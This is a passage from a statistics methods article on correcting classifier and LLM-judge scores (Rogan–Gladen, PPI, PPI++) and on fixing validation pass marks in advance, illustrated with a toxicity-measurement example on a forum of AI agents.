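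These intervals treat the human labels as correct. *From Self-Confidence to Statistical Accuracy* (2026) points out that if they aren't, the estimated error rates measure agreement with the annotator rather than accuracy. When a class is rare, even a few labelling errors have a large effect. Suppose 4% of posts are toxic, and raters catch all of them but also call 2% of harmless posts toxic. About a third of their "toxic" labels are then wrong. A classifier with a true sensitivity of 80% would appear to have a sensitivity of 56%, because it correctly leaves most of the mislabelled posts unflagged. The Rogan–Gladen estimate would be 5.9%, the share of posts these raters would label toxic. The team could correct for the raters' errors too if it knew their error rates and if raters and classifier made their mistakes independently.

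### Prediction-powered inference

Another way to use human labels is to measure the classifier's overall bias directly, without estimating sensitivity and specificity. Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2023), in *Prediction-Powered Inference*, developed this into a general method, usually shortened to PPI. For the second group of agents on the video game forum, it would work like this:

- a. The classifier scores 10,000 posts and flags 10.9% of them.
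- b. People label another 1,000 posts, drawn at random from the same group, and call 45 of them toxic.
- c. The classifier flags 112 of those 1,000 posts, so it overstates toxicity by 6.7 percentage points.
- d. The team subtracts 6.7 from 10.9 and gets 4.2%.

The labelled posts alone would have given 4.5%. The PPI estimate is lower because the classifier flagged a slightly higher share of posts in the labelled sample than in the larger one, which suggests that the labelled sample was a little more toxic than usual.

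PPI gives an unbiased estimate however bad the classifier is, as long as the labelled posts are a random sample of the posts in question and the classifier is independent of the labels. *Demystifying Prediction Powered Inference* (2026) warns that intervals become too narrow if the same data are used to train the model and to compute the estimate. The forum team would make a milder version of this mistake if it chose the classifier's cut-off using its 1,000 labels and then reused them in the estimate.

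The 95% interval is

estimate ± 1.96 × √(variance of the classifier's errors / number of labelled posts + variance of its flags / number of unlabelled posts)

With plenty of unlabelled posts, the first term dominates. PPI therefore beats human labels alone when the classifier's errors vary less than the labels. In one of Angelopoulos and colleagues' examples, a computer vision model helped estimate the share of galaxies with spiral arms. Showing that the share was more than 20% took 189 human labels with PPI and 449 without.

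On the forum, PPI does worse than human labels alone. The classifier's flags differ from the human labels on 85 of the 1,000 posts, while only 45 posts are toxic, so using the flags at full weight adds more noise than it removes.

Angelopoulos, Duchi and Zrnic (2023), in *PPI++*, solve this by giving the classifier a weight, λ:

estimate = labelled rate + λ × (flagged rate among unlabelled posts − flagged rate among labelled posts)

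A weight of 0 ignores the classifier, and a weight of 1 gives ordinary PPI. The weight that minimises the variance is

λ = covariance of labels and flags / ((1 + n/N) × variance of flags)

where n is the number of labelled posts and N the number of unlabelled ones. If the classifier's flags have nothing to do with the labels, the covariance is zero and the method falls back on the labels. For the second group λ is about 0.29. The table compares the methods on the same data.

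| Method | Estimate | 95% margin, in percentage points |
|---|---|---|
| Human labels alone | 4.5% | ±1.3 |
| Rogan–Gladen, with this group's own error rates | 4.1% | ±2.5 |
| PPI | 4.2% | ±1.9 |
| PPI++ | 4.4% | ±1.1 |

All four are consistent with the true rate of 4%, but adding 10,000 automatic scores to the 1,000 human labels improved the estimate only slightly, and only with PPI++.

In *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation*, Chen, Lu and colleagues (2026) prove that the order of the last three rows holds generally for yes-or-no labels. In large samples, PPI has a smaller variance than Rogan–Gladen unless the judge is perfect, and PPI++ with the best weight is as precise as any standard method can be without further assumptions. In their simulations with a poor judge (J = 0.2), Rogan–Gladen intervals were about ten times as wide as PPI++ intervals.

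They also tried the methods on votes from Chatbot Arena, where users compare answers from two models. They estimated how often people preferred Claude Opus 4 to each of three rivals, using an LLM judge and human votes on a random tenth of the comparisons. The 90% intervals were 27 to 30 points wide with PPI++, 35 to 44 with PPI and 76 to 96 with Rogan–Gladen. An interval 90 points wide gives almost no information about a win rate. Each estimate had only about 41 to 49 human votes, but by the ordinary formula those votes alone would give intervals about 23 to 26 points wide, so the LLM judges apparently added no precision.

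Lee and colleagues calculate that a corrected judge beats human labels alone only if its sensitivity and specificity are both at least about 85%, assuming that the two are equal and automatic scores are unlimited. That is the minimum in the most favourable case, where the true rate is 50%. None of the seven judges they tested on Chatbot Arena was accurate enough, although GPT-4.1-mini was on AlpacaEval, an easier benchmark. A team that has to collect new labels for every system therefore has little reason to use Rogan–Gladen. Its advantage is that, under the right conditions, a team can label one system's outputs and use those labels to correct the scores of many others.

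### Can one calibration set serve several systems?

Labelling 1,000 posts takes 25 hours of raters' time. Calibrating separately for twenty versions of the agents would take 500 hours, while a shared calibration set would still take 25.

Lee and colleagues argue for sharing. They assume that a judge's sensitivity and specificity stay the same across datasets, while the true rate may change. They consider this realistic because evaluators usually keep the same judge and prompt. Under this assumption, Rogan–Gladen remains unbiased but PPI does not. Suppose the team labels posts from the first video game group, and PPI estimates that the classifier overstates toxicity there by 4 points. The team then applies this correction to a third group with the same error rates but a true rate of 20%. The flagged rate in that group is also 20%, because the misses and false alarms cancel out. PPI subtracts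 4 points and gives 16%, while Rogan–Gladen gives the correct 20%.

When Angelopoulos and colleagues counted plankton in images from one year using labels from the year before, the proportion of plankton had changed, so they replaced the simple subtraction with a correction based on the classifier's error rates in each class. With two classes, this correction gives the same estimate as Rogan–Gladen. Fiedler shows that when PPI++ uses another system's labels, it is unbiased only with the weight λ = 1/J, which turns it into the Rogan–Gladen estimator.

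Everyone in this dispute accepts that models can share a correction if the judge's error rates are stable across them, but they disagree about how often that is the case. Fiedler first simulated two models whose accuracy differed by 5 points, and a judge whose J was 0.3 on the first model. As the judge became better at grading the second model than the first, the shared correction became steadily more biased. Once J differed by 0.3, the corrected comparison was further from the truth than the uncorrected one, and its intervals contained the truth less often. PPI++ with labels from each model remained close to its nominal 95% coverage.

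For a test on real data, Fiedler used answers from Gemma 3 12B and Qwen 2.5 7B to MMLU-Pro, a set of difficult multiple-choice questions. An LLM judge read each model's reasoning without its final answer and decided whether the reasoning led to the right answer. The answer key supplied the true labels, so Fiedler knew each model's true accuracy. Fiedler used a random third of the questions for calibration and the rest for testing. The shared correction used labels for Qwen's answers only.

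The table shows Gemma's accuracy minus Qwen's, in percentage points, with Mistral Large as the judge. The 95% intervals are in brackets.

| Method | Mathematics | Biology |
|---|---|---|
| True difference | +0.3 | +4.8 |
| Uncorrected | −4.6 (−7.8 to −1.6) | −12.7 (−17.3 to −7.9) |
| Rogan–Gladen, shared calibration | −8.9 (−15.6 to −3.0) | −33.0 (−49.3 to −19.4) |
| Rogan–Gladen, separate calibration, twice the labels | −3.7 (−17.6 to +8.1) | −0.2 (−63.5 to +52.8) |
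| PPI++, separate calibration, same number of labels as shared | −0.9 (−8.4 to +5.9) | +14.9 (+5.9 to +23.7) |

Gemma was the better model in biology, but the shared correction put it 33 points behind Qwen, with an interval far from zero. The judge accepted 98.8% of Qwen's correct answers but only 74.6% of Gemma's. Because the correction used Qwen's rate for both models, Gemma's wrongly rejected answers were counted as real mistakes.

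The uncorrected comparison already had the wrong sign, and a shared correction could not have fixed it. When two systems share one set of error rates, the specificity terms cancel and the corrected difference is the uncorrected difference divided by J. In biology, J was 0.38 for Qwen, so a difference of −12.7 becomes about −33. Dividing by a positive J never changes which system is ahead. If the forum team only wants to know which version of its agents is more toxic, a shared correction adds no information to the flagged rates, and if those rates are misleading, it makes the error look larger.

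In biology, PPI++ got the direction of the gap between Gemma and Qwen right but overestimated its size, and its interval also missed the true value. With a judge this weak, PPI++ relies almost entirely on the labelled questions, so the most likely explanation is that Gemma did unusually well, and Qwen unusually badly, on the third of the questions that Fiedler happened to use for calibration.

### J and its difference between systems

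Fiedler recommends checking two quantities before relying on a corrected score. The first is J for each system, since a low J makes every correction unstable. The second is ΔJ, the difference in J between the systems. If its confidence interval excludes zero, using one shared correction for both systems is indefensible. In biology, J was 0.09 for Gemma and 0.38 for Qwen, and the interval for ΔJ ran from −0.46 to −0.13, so both checks clearly indicated a problem. In mathematics, the interval included zero (−0.25 to 0.02), yet the shared correction still produced a significant difference between two equally good models. Fiedler therefore treats the checks only as warnings, and does not take passing them as justification for a shared correction.

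Fiedler's bias formula also implies that ΔJ can miss bias. If specificity falls by three points and sensitivity rises by three, ΔJ is zero, but the second video game group's toxicity would still appear to be 8% instead of 4%. A classifier that scores all slang higher would probably produce this pattern, because it would flag more harmless posts and more toxic ones. Something similar happened with Fiedler's engineering questions. Mistral Large had a specificity of 0.64 on Gemma's answers and 0.80 on Qwen's, but its sensitivity was slightly higher on Gemma's. The interval for ΔJ included zero, but the interval for the difference in specificity clearly excluded it. The shared correction gave Gemma a lead of 20.8 points when the true lead was 1.2. The forum team should therefore compare sensitivity and specificity separately, and focus mostly on specificity when toxicity is rare.

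The voting data from Chen and colleagues also suggest that error rates vary. The J of one judge, GPT-4o-mini, was 0.43 when Claude's opponent was Gemini 2.5 Flash and 0.14 when it was Qwen3-235B. With so few votes, each estimate has a standard error of about 0.13, so some of this variation is probably chance. By contrast, *Benchmarking LLM Judges for Voice-Agent Evaluation* (2026) found that the ratio between human and judge scores was stable enough for a simple correction factor on most of its metrics, but it advises setting the factor separately for each domain and each metric.

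Checking the assumption requires much of the labelling it was meant to avoid. To have an 80% chance of detecting a fall in specificity from 0.95 to 0.92, the forum team would need about 1,050 harmless posts from each group, about as many as it would need to calibrate each group separately. A smaller sample would reliably detect only larger differences, but in the example, a three-point difference is enough to double the apparent toxicity.

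If the team knows what causes the errors, a compromise is to estimate error rates separately for each kind of output. Lee and colleagues suggest this, acknowledging that length, style or the type of prompt may affect a judge. Suppose the classifier's specificity is 0.97 on plain posts and 0.87 on slangy ones, in both groups. If 20% of the first group's harmless posts are slangy, its overall specificity is 0.95. If half of the second group's harmless posts are slangy, its overall specificity is 0.92. Correcting plain and slangy posts separately and then combining them would give the right answer for both groups from one calibration set. This would fail if the second group's posts also differed in some way that affects the classifier but that the team had not measured, such as sarcasm.

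Sharing is reasonable when systems differ little in how they write, for example when the team repeats one training run with different random seeds or follows the same agents from week to week. The team should still spot-check each system. A comparison from before and after training is about the worst case for sharing, because training is meant to change what the agents write. For that comparison, the team should label posts from both versions and use PPI++. With only two versions, this need not require more labels, since PPI++ did better in Fiedler's mathematics test with the same total number.

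### Continuous scores and oversampled posts

The methods so far use only whether the classifier flagged a post, not its score. That score is not necessarily a probability. Among posts that score 0.8, the share that people call toxic may be well above or below 80%, as Perspective's users have found. *Calibrate-Extrapolate* (Wu and Resnick, 2024) describes how to estimate a calibration curve, which maps each score to the probability that people would call the post toxic. The simplest way is to divide the scores into bands and calculate the share of toxic labels in each. Isotonic regression also requires that the curve never fall as the score rises, and Platt scaling fits a smooth S-shaped curve. Averaging the curve's values over all posts gives the estimated true rate.

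If the team oversamples some score ranges for labelling, as Kumar and colleagues did, it has to reweight the results. In the table, posts scoring above 0.7 make up 3% of the forum's posts but 30% of the labelled sample.

| Score | Share of all posts | Posts labelled | Labelled toxic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below 0.3 | 90% | 400 | 4 (1%) |
| 0.3 to 0.7 | 7% | 300 | 60 (20%) |
| Above 0.7 | 3% | 300 | 180 (60%) |

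People called 244 of the 1,000 labelled posts toxic, or 24.4%. Weighting each band's rate by its share of the forum gives 0.90 × 1% + 0.07 × 20% + 0.03 × 60%, or 4.1%. Sensitivity and specificity need the same weighting. With a cut-off of 0.7, sensitivity is 74% and specificity is 84% in the raw sample, but they are 44% and 99% after weighting. Putting the raw figures into the Rogan–Gladen formula would give a negative rate of toxicity.

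A calibration curve doesn't show whether the calibration will hold for another system. Suppose that both methods gave a rate of 4.1% before training, and that after training the three bands hold 80%, 13% and 7% of posts. If the curve is unchanged, the true rate is now 7.6%. If sensitivity and specificity at the cut-off of 0.7 are unchanged, the Rogan–Gladen estimate is 13.5%, almost twice as high. Wu and Resnick explain that assuming a stable curve dampens any change in the scores, while assuming that each class keeps the same distribution of scores amplifies it, sometimes to an estimate of 0% or 100%.

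The better assumption depends on what changed. If the agents post more insults of the same kinds as before, the distribution of scores within each class should stay the same, and the higher figure is more credible. If the proportion of toxic posts at each score stays the same, the lower figure is more credible. Neither assumption holds if training has changed the agents' slang. Wu and Resnick used a calibration set from August 2021 to track toxic comments on Reddit, Twitter and YouTube through 2022, and calculated estimates for each week under different assumptions. The gap between such estimates shows how much the result depends on the assumption. A more accurate classifier makes the gap smaller. Otherwise, the team can close it only by labelling some of the new posts.

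## What threshold must a metric pass, and how is it fixed in advance?

The forum team can correct the scores of any classifier, however poor, so it still has to decide how good a classifier must be for its scores to count as evidence. A requirement such as "at least 80% agreement with people" tests the classifier only if the team chose it before seeing the classifier's results.

### Three thresholds that are easy to confuse

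| Threshold | What it decides | Example for the forum |
|---|---|---|
| Cut-off | Which posts count as toxic | A score of 0.7 |
| Pass mark | Whether the team may use the classifier at all | A kappa of 0.50 with the raters' majority label |
| Smallest difference that counts | Whether a rise in toxicity is a finding | 3 percentage points, after correction |

A classifier can clear the pass mark at one cut-off and miss it at another. It can also clear it and then show a rise too small to matter.

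Statistical significance is a poor guide to the smallest difference that should count. With 10,000 posts from each period, a rise in flagged posts from 4.0% to 4.6% is significant at the 5% level. But a change in the false alarm rate much smaller than three points could cause that whole rise, and the team would need about 1,050 harmless posts from each version to have a good chance of detecting even a three-point change. The smallest difference that counts should be at least as large as the change in errors that the validation could have missed.

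### What goes wrong when a team chooses afterwards

At the team's cut-off, flagged posts rose from 4% to 10%, a 2.5-fold increase. Suppose a lower cut-off would have shown a rise from 12% to 15%, and a higher one a rise from 0.5% to 3%. If the team chose the cut-off after seeing these figures, it could report that toxicity rose by a quarter or that it rose sixfold.

Choosing among metrics has a similar effect. Suppose the team writes ten prompts for an LLM judge, each of which would agree with people on 80% of posts in the long run. The team tests them all on the same 100 posts, with a pass mark of 85%. Each prompt has about a 13% chance of passing by luck. If the prompts' errors were unrelated, there would be a 75% chance that at least one passed, and the best of the ten would average about 86%. Real prompts for one model share many errors, so the effect would be smaller. The winning prompt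 would still average only 80% on new posts.

The remedy is to use separate data for tuning and checking. The team can try any number of prompts and cut-offs on one set of labelled posts, then test its final choice once on another. If that choice fails and the team adjusts it, the second set has become tuning data and the team needs a third. Results obtained without this step, such as Lavie and colleagues' F1 scores for catastrophic translations, are best-case figures.

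If the pass mark isn't fixed in advance, a team that gets a kappa of 0.55 can easily find a published scale on which 0.55 sounds acceptable.

### Where conventional pass marks come from

The table shows three sets of marks for agreement corrected for chance, as Caban presents them.

| Source | Statistic | Marks |
|---|---|---|
| Landis and Koch | Kappa | Above 0.21 "fair", above 0.41 "moderate", above 0.61 "substantial" |
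| Krippendorff | Alpha | 0.667 for tentative conclusions, 0.80 for reliable ones |
| Caban | Alpha | 0.67 for exploratory tests, 0.70 for scores of safety, bias, fairness or risk, 0.80 for scores that decide deployment or regulatory compliance |

AI papers cite the Landis–Koch scale most often, but it comes from behavioural research with human raters, and Caban objects to using it as a standard for LLM judges. Of Caban's three thresholds, the lowest follows Krippendorff and the other two are proposals. Stricter thresholds make sense when more is at stake, but all of these numbers are conventions. Neither a kappa of 0.62 nor one of 0.60 shows whether the forum's classifier can detect a three-point rise in toxicity.

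One advantage of a conventional threshold is that a team that adopts it in advance cannot fit it to the results. Caban describes an audit of annotation practices that reported an alpha of 0.585 and called it "decent", although it is below both of Krippendorff's thresholds. When ratings fall short, Caban advises keeping the threshold and concluding that the construct is not defined well enough. In one study that Caban cites, three certified psychiatrists rated a language model's responses about mental health and reached an alpha of −0.203, which is worse than chance, so no pass mark for a metric would make sense with such ratings.

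Caban's survey of 55 papers also fell short of its own threshold, an alpha of 0.67, on one question. The four raters reached only 0.54 when judging whether each paper had used a suitable measure of agreement. Caban kept the threshold at 0.67 and based the main argument on a question that the raters had answered consistently.

Fixed thresholds also ignore how closely people agree on the same task. Caban cites another study in which a GPT-4o-mini judge had a kappa of 0.567 with human annotators, which is "moderate" on the Landis–Koch scale. The two annotators had a kappa of 0.835 with each other, so the judge agreed with them much less than they agreed with each other. Where people only reach 0.40 with each other, a threshold of 0.80 would reject every metric.

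### Doing as well as a human rater

Under a relative standard, a metric passes if it does about as well as another human rater would. Calderon, Reichart and Dror (2025), in *The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge*, turned this into a statistical procedure. They designed it for LLMs, but it works for any metric that gives the same kind of labels as people. It has six steps:

- a. At least three people and the metric label the same items, usually 50 to 100 of them.
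- b. The researchers leave out one person. For each item, they calculate what share of the remaining people chose the same label as the metric, and what share chose the same label as the person left out.
- c. They find the share of items on which the metric did at least as well as that person, ρₘ, and the share on which the person did at least as well as the metric, ρₚ. Ties count towards both.
- d. They subtract a cost allowance, ε, from the person's share, because people are slower and more expensive. The metric beats that person if ρₘ is significantly higher than ρₚ − ε.
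- e. They repeat this for each person and correct for having run several tests.
- f. The winning rate is the share of people the metric beats. The metric passes if this is at least 0.5.

Suppose the first two of three forum raters call a post toxic, the third does not, and the classifier flags it as toxic. If the third rater is left out, the classifier matches both remaining raters and the third rater matches neither, so the classifier wins. If the first rater is left out instead, the classifier and the first rater each match one of the remaining two, so they tie.

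Suppose that over 100 posts, the classifier does at least as well as one rater on 86, and the rater does at least as well as the classifier on 90. The classifier is 4 points behind, with a standard error of about 5 points. It beats this rater with an allowance of 20 points (p < 0.001) but not with an allowance of 10 (p = 0.11), so the plan has to specify the allowance.

Calderon and colleagues set ε to 0.2 when the raters were experts, 0.15 for skilled annotators and 0.1 for crowd workers. Experts get the largest allowance because their labels cost the most. This is reasonable for someone deciding whether to pay for more labels, but a metric's errors harm a benchmark just as much when the human labels it replaces are expensive. A team choosing ε should base it on how much error the metric can make without undermining the team's claim.

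In tests of six LLMs on ten datasets, at least one LLM passed on nine of them with some form of prompt. Results also varied within datasets. On images of skin lesions, all the models tested passed on questions about colour but struggled with asymmetry and irregular borders. Similarly, a toxicity classifier could match human judgements on insults but not on threats.

A metric can fail simply because it was tested on too few items. With an allowance of 0.2, the best LLM for a dataset usually began to pass with fewer than 100 items, but with 0.1 it typically needed 100 to 150.

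The basic procedure also has a serious weakness when one label is rare. Suppose three raters agree perfectly on 100 posts, of which five are toxic, and a classifier never flags anything. It ties with every rater on 95 posts and loses on five, so it trails each of them by 5 percentage points. That gap is significantly smaller than an allowance of 10 points (p = 0.012), so this useless classifier counts as beating all three raters and passes. Calderon and colleagues propose a modified version for unbalanced labels, which the forum team would need.

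### Testing a mixed panel

In large annotation projects, many people often share the work and each labels only a few items. The alternative annotator test requires the same people to label every item. Omar, Dror and colleagues (2026) collected 20 datasets in *ALTRA-TEST*, and 11 of them did not meet the requirements of existing tests. Their AltRA-Test requires at least three human labels per item, but not a record of who gave them.

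The test draws a random sample of items, with replacement, and three human labels for each. It then makes a copy of this panel in which the LLM's label replaces one of the three. If αₕ is Krippendorff's alpha for the human panel and αₘ is alpha for the mixed one, the LLM does well enough in that sample when

αₘ − αₕ + c(1 − αₕ) > 0

The researchers draw hundreds of such samples, and the LLM passes if it does well enough in at least about 95% of them. With the recommended c of 0.1, replacing one person with the LLM may increase disagreement by no more than a tenth. The mixed panel's alpha may therefore be as low as 0.56 if the human panel's is 0.60, or 0.89 if the human panel's is 0.90. The margin shrinks for larger panels, because one label matters less.

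This is a non-inferiority test, so the LLM passes only if the evidence shows that it is not worse than a person by more than the margin. An ordinary test for a difference would be unsuitable because it assumes the two are equal until the data show otherwise. With 20 items, it would rarely find a significant difference between any judge and a person, and a team could mistake that for evidence that they are equally good.

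Using alpha also deals with the classifier that never flags anything. In the example with five toxic posts, adding that classifier to the panel would lower alpha from 1 to about 0.48, and the margin would be zero.

Omar and colleagues chose c = 0.1 using simulations in which they knew the right answers, then kept it fixed for real data. In the simulations, LLMs that were more accurate than people passed the test 88% of the time with 100 items and 98% with 200, while less accurate ones passed less than 5% of the time. On one real dataset of small images, which had an independent answer key, eight of the nine combinations of LLM and prompt that were at least as accurate as the average person passed, and none of the 36 less accurate ones did.

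Across 18 LLMs and 20 datasets, 71 of 201 pairings passed when every model had to reason step by step before answering. The number rose to 95 when the researchers counted a pass with any of up to five prompting methods. Some of the 24 extra passes may be genuine, since a prompt can suit a task, but some may be luck that checking on separate data would remove. No LLM passed on a dataset of hate speech.

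The LLMs that passed with 300 items often needed only about 100. A team should still fix the number of items in advance, because adding items until a metric passes makes it more likely to pass by luck.

A metric can pass the test without being as good as people. The test replaces one label in three with the metric's, so the other two raters can outvote its mistakes. They can't do that in a benchmark that uses the metric as its anchor, because every label there comes from the metric.

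### When the human raters are poor

Both tests compare the metric with whichever raters the researchers hired, so a weak group makes the tests easier to pass. Calderon and colleagues warn that someone could choose such a group deliberately. They recommend always reporting how well the raters agree and, when agreement is low, using more items and an allowance below 0.1.

The AltRA-Test is most lenient when people agree least. If human alpha is 0.20, the margin is 0.08, so the mixed panel's alpha can be two-fifths lower and still pass. At lower levels, even random labels can pass. A panel of three has three pairs of raters, and if random labels replace one person, only one pair still agrees better than chance, so alpha falls to about a third of its value. A human alpha of 0.10 would fall to about 0.03, and that drop of 0.07 is within the margin of 0.09. In simulations, Omar and colleagues found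 that random labels began to pass once human alpha fell below about 0.1, and they recommend using the test only when it is at least 0.2. The relative standard therefore also needs a fixed minimum, and 0.2 is another convention.

High agreement doesn't make a metric valid if the raters share a bias. In 2020, a metric that preferred literal translations could have looked like an excellent substitute for WMT's crowd workers, who seem to have had the same preference. Omar and colleagues acknowledge that their test cannot detect errors that an LLM shares with people.

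It can also hide a group's disagreement. On a dataset about the safety of chatbot conversations, four LLMs passed when the panels came from all the raters. Only Gemma 3 12B also passed within each of 13 demographic groups. The other three failed among Latinx raters. If the forum team cares how a particular group sees posts, it should apply the pass mark to that group separately.

### ProactBench: a plan without a pass mark

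Pre-registration means recording a plan before collecting the data, so that readers can check whether the researchers followed it. Harfi, Salimi and colleagues (2026) pre-registered the human check of the LLM judge in *ProactBench*, a benchmark that tests whether an assistant acts on needs that a user has implied but not stated. For example, an assistant might suggest how to pack the car to someone about to install an artwork. The judge, GPT-5.4, marks each response as a pass, partial or fail.

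The plan named three main statistics:

- a. Krippendorff's alpha among the human raters.
- b. Cohen's kappa between the judge and the majority of at least three raters.
- c. Cohen's kappa between the judge and each individual rating.

It also set a rule to exclude anyone who had rated at least five items and had a kappa below 0.10 with the judge.

The sample had 60 items, with 20 from each of the benchmark's three categories, 12 responses from each of five models, and a near-equal mix of the judge's three marks. Eighteen people gave 275 ratings. The exclusion rule removed one person, which left 258 ratings, and only 45 of the 60 items had the three ratings needed for a majority.

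| Result | Estimate | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Alpha among raters | 0.69 | 0.60 to 0.76 |
| Kappa, judge and majority, all disagreements equal | 0.45 | 0.23 to 0.65 |
| Kappa, judge and majority, larger disagreements weighted more | 0.59 | 0.34 to 0.79 |
| Kappa, judge and individual ratings, weighted the same way | 0.50 | 0.40 to 0.60 |

The judge matched the majority exactly on 29 of the 45 items and was one step away on another 13. On the remaining three, people passed the item and the judge failed it. People were more lenient than the judge in 11 of the 16 disagreements. Harfi and colleagues see no systematic bias in this, but 16 disagreements are too few to rule one out.

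The same labels gave a kappa of 0.45 or 0.59 depending on the weighting. The researchers had pre-registered that they would report both, so they could not choose the more favourable value after seeing the results.

But the plan did not specify what result would count as a failure. Harfi and colleagues conclude that the judge is good enough for comparing overall pass rates, and the evidence doesn't clearly support or contradict them. The interval for the weighted kappa runs from "fair" to "substantial" on the Landis–Koch scale. The raters' alpha of 0.69 is above Caban's threshold for exploratory work and just below the one for safety scores, but its interval includes both thresholds.

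The exclusion rule was also circular, since it removed people for disagreeing with the judge they were there to check. The effect was small, as the kappa for individual ratings was 0.48 with everyone included instead of 0.50. Harfi and colleagues disclose this, and readers can see it because the rule was public. A better rule would have compared each person's ratings with those of the other raters, or with the answers to items where the answer was clear.

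Reasonable agreement with people also did not establish how large a difference the judge could reliably measure. The judge agreed best with people on responses given after the user had said the task was finished, with a weighted kappa of 0.79 on 18 items. On a sample of 50 dialogues, GPT-5.5 led the next model in this category by 25.5 points with GPT-5.4 as judge, 8.2 with Claude Opus 4.7 and 5.0 with Kimi K2.6. GPT-5.5 came first with all three judges, but if the plan had required a ten-point lead, only GPT-5.4's scores would have supported the finding.

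### StoreBench: keeping the gate and rebuilding the task

*StoreBench* (Raghuvanshi, Vedere and Wang, 2026) sets pass marks for agents, not metrics, but its method suggests how to set them for metrics too. The agents run a simulated online clothing shop, usually for 30 to 45 days. They are scored from 0 to 1, mostly on profit and partly on prompt shipping, refunds and staying on duty.

The researchers first ran scripted strategies through every task to give the scores meaning. One strategy ships every order and makes no other decisions, one follows a checklist, and one uses simple rules to decide what is most urgent. The pass mark is normally halfway between the scores of the two best honest strategies. In one version of the steady-trading task, the checklist scored 0.67 and the urgency rules scored 0.77, so the pass mark was 0.72.

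Each task also had to pass four gates:

- a. The two strategies that use judgement must outscore those that don't.
- b. The better of the two must beat indiscriminate shipping by a minimum gap.
- c. The pass mark must be far enough from the reference scores that random variation won't keep changing the result.
- d. A strategy built from known ways of cheating must do worse than honest trading.

A task called "skeleton-crew" failed the second gate because indiscriminate shipping earned more than following the urgency rules. The researchers changed the task and measured everything again, without lowering the required gap.

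The marks came from the scripts, so the researchers could not have adjusted them to suit a favoured model. On the main tasks, the urgency rules passed 97% of the time and the best model, DeepSeek-V4-Pro, passed 49%. Human experts had a slightly higher average score than DeepSeek (0.708 against 0.700) but passed only 39% of the time, because their scores varied more. A pass rate and an average can therefore rank the same competitors differently, so a plan should specify which one counts.

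Raghuvanshi and colleagues wrote the reference strategies themselves, and rebuilding a task until the urgency rules win biases the benchmark toward that style of management.

The forum team could set its pass mark in the same way, using reference classifiers on its tuning posts. Suppose a list of swear words has a kappa of 0.30 with the raters' majority label, and an additional human rater has a kappa of 0.70. The pass mark would be 0.50, halfway between them. If the word list did as well as the person, the sample would contain too few posts that require judgement, and the team should collect harder ones before testing anything.

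### How many items are enough?

If a metric agrees with people on a share p of n randomly chosen items, the approximate 95% interval is

p ± 1.96 × √(p(1 − p)/n)

Suppose the pass mark is 80% and the observed agreement is 85%.

| Items | 95% interval |
|---|---|
| 45 | 75% to 95% |
| 100 | 78% to 92% |
| 200 | 80% to 90% |
| 500 | 82% to 88% |

With 100 items, the margin of error is about 7 points, so 85% agreement does not show that the true figure is above 80%. With 200 items, the lower limit is 80.05%, but a more accurate version of the formula puts it slightly below 80%, so about 250 items would be safer.

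If true agreement is 85%, the observed figure will be below 85% about half the time, and the team needs about 470 items to have an 80% chance of showing that agreement exceeds 80%. The replacement tests need only about 100 items because it is easier to determine whether a metric is worse than a person by more than a stated margin.

Rare labels require a larger sample. If 5% of posts are toxic, a random sample of 1,000 contains about 50 toxic ones, and a sensitivity of 80% measured on those 50 has a margin of error of about 11 percentage points. To reduce it, the team could label several thousand posts, or oversample posts that are likely to be toxic and reweight the results. Raw agreement is unsuitable as a pass mark when toxicity is this rare.

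### What the written plan should fix

| Decision | The forum team's entry |
|---|---|
| Claim | People would call a larger share of posts toxic after training than before |
| Metric | A named version of the classifier, with the cut-off chosen on 500 tuning posts |
| Checking data | 1,000 new posts from each version of the agents, with three raters per post |
| Raters | Alpha of at least 0.67 among themselves; exclusions based on clear control posts, never on agreement with the classifier |
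| Main statistic | Kappa between the classifier and the majority label, separately for each version |
| Pass mark | The lower limit of the 95% interval is above 0.50 for both versions |
| Smallest difference that counts | 3 percentage points, after correction with labels from each version |
| Other results to report | Sensitivity, specificity and every cut-off or prompt the team tried |

The lower limit must pass the threshold, rather than just the estimate, so that a small sample cannot help a poor classifier pass. The team should date the plan and publish it before anyone compares the classifier with the new labels.

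The team also has to write into the plan what it will do after a failure. If the raters miss their own pass mark, the team rewrites the definition of toxicity and starts again with new posts. If the raters agree but the classifier fails on either version, the team publishes the failed check and makes no claim based on the classifier's scores. It can still estimate toxicity from the 2,000 human labels alone, with a wider interval. It may also replace or retrain the classifier, but the new one must meet the same pass mark on posts nobody has used before.

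## What evidence of validity is needed beyond agreement with raters?

A classifier can meet the forum team's requirement of a kappa above 0.50 with the raters without measuring toxicity. Suppose that on another forum, 80 of 1,000 posts contain swear words, and 60 of those 80 are toxic. Another 20 toxic posts insult people without swearing. A classifier that flags only the posts with swear words would get 960 posts right and reach a kappa of 0.73, even if the raters made no mistakes. If training then taught the agents to replace swearing with polite insults, the flagged rate would fall while toxicity rose.

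Raters may also use the wrong cue. *Correct Codes for the Wrong Reasons?* (Pita, 2026) describes a study in which ChatGPT and human raters read transcripts of speed dates and scored romantic attraction. ChatGPT's scores correlated with the raters' at 0.21 to 0.35, but only at about 0.12 with whether the couples had exchanged contact details, and the raters predicted this no better. Both took negation as a sign of rejection, although in these transcripts it weakly predicted attraction.

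Shortcuts are most harmful when researchers compare groups. In another study that Pita cites, four LLMs coded 2,407 interviews with Rohingya refugees and their Bangladeshi hosts. On ten of the 19 codes, the models' errors were related to who was speaking. For the code on low educational ambition, the errors were large enough to reverse a real relationship. A model trained on the human codes had biased errors on only one code, so task difficulty does not explain the problem. The forum team is comparing two groups of posts, so it faces the same risk.

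### Five sources of evidence

The testing standards that define validity as support for an interpretation also list five sources of that support. *From Prompts to Constructs* (Lin, 2027) applies them to research on language models. The table gives a test of the forum's classifier for each source.

| Source | Question | Test |
|---|---|---|
| Content | Do the test posts cover everything in the definition? | Collect at least 50 posts each of insults, threats, slurs and attempts to drive someone out |
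| Response process | What in a post produces the score? | Remove the swearing, keep the meaning and score the post again |
| Internal structure | Do the parts of the measure fit together as expected? | Check whether separate scores for insults and threats can be told apart |
| Relations to other variables | Do scores go with what they should, and only that? | Compare them with complaints to moderators and with post length |
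| Consequences | What happens when people act on the scores? | Check whose harmless posts a filter would remove |

An evaluation with careful ratings can still mislead researchers if its tasks and rating criteria do not represent real use. In *Evaluation Validity in Information Retrieval*, Thomas, Craswell and colleagues (2026) describe an early TREC competition for web search engines in which several teams concluded that hyperlink data was useless or harmful, although it is extremely helpful for web search. They reached this conclusion because the competition's tasks and its criteria for a relevant page did not represent how people use the web.

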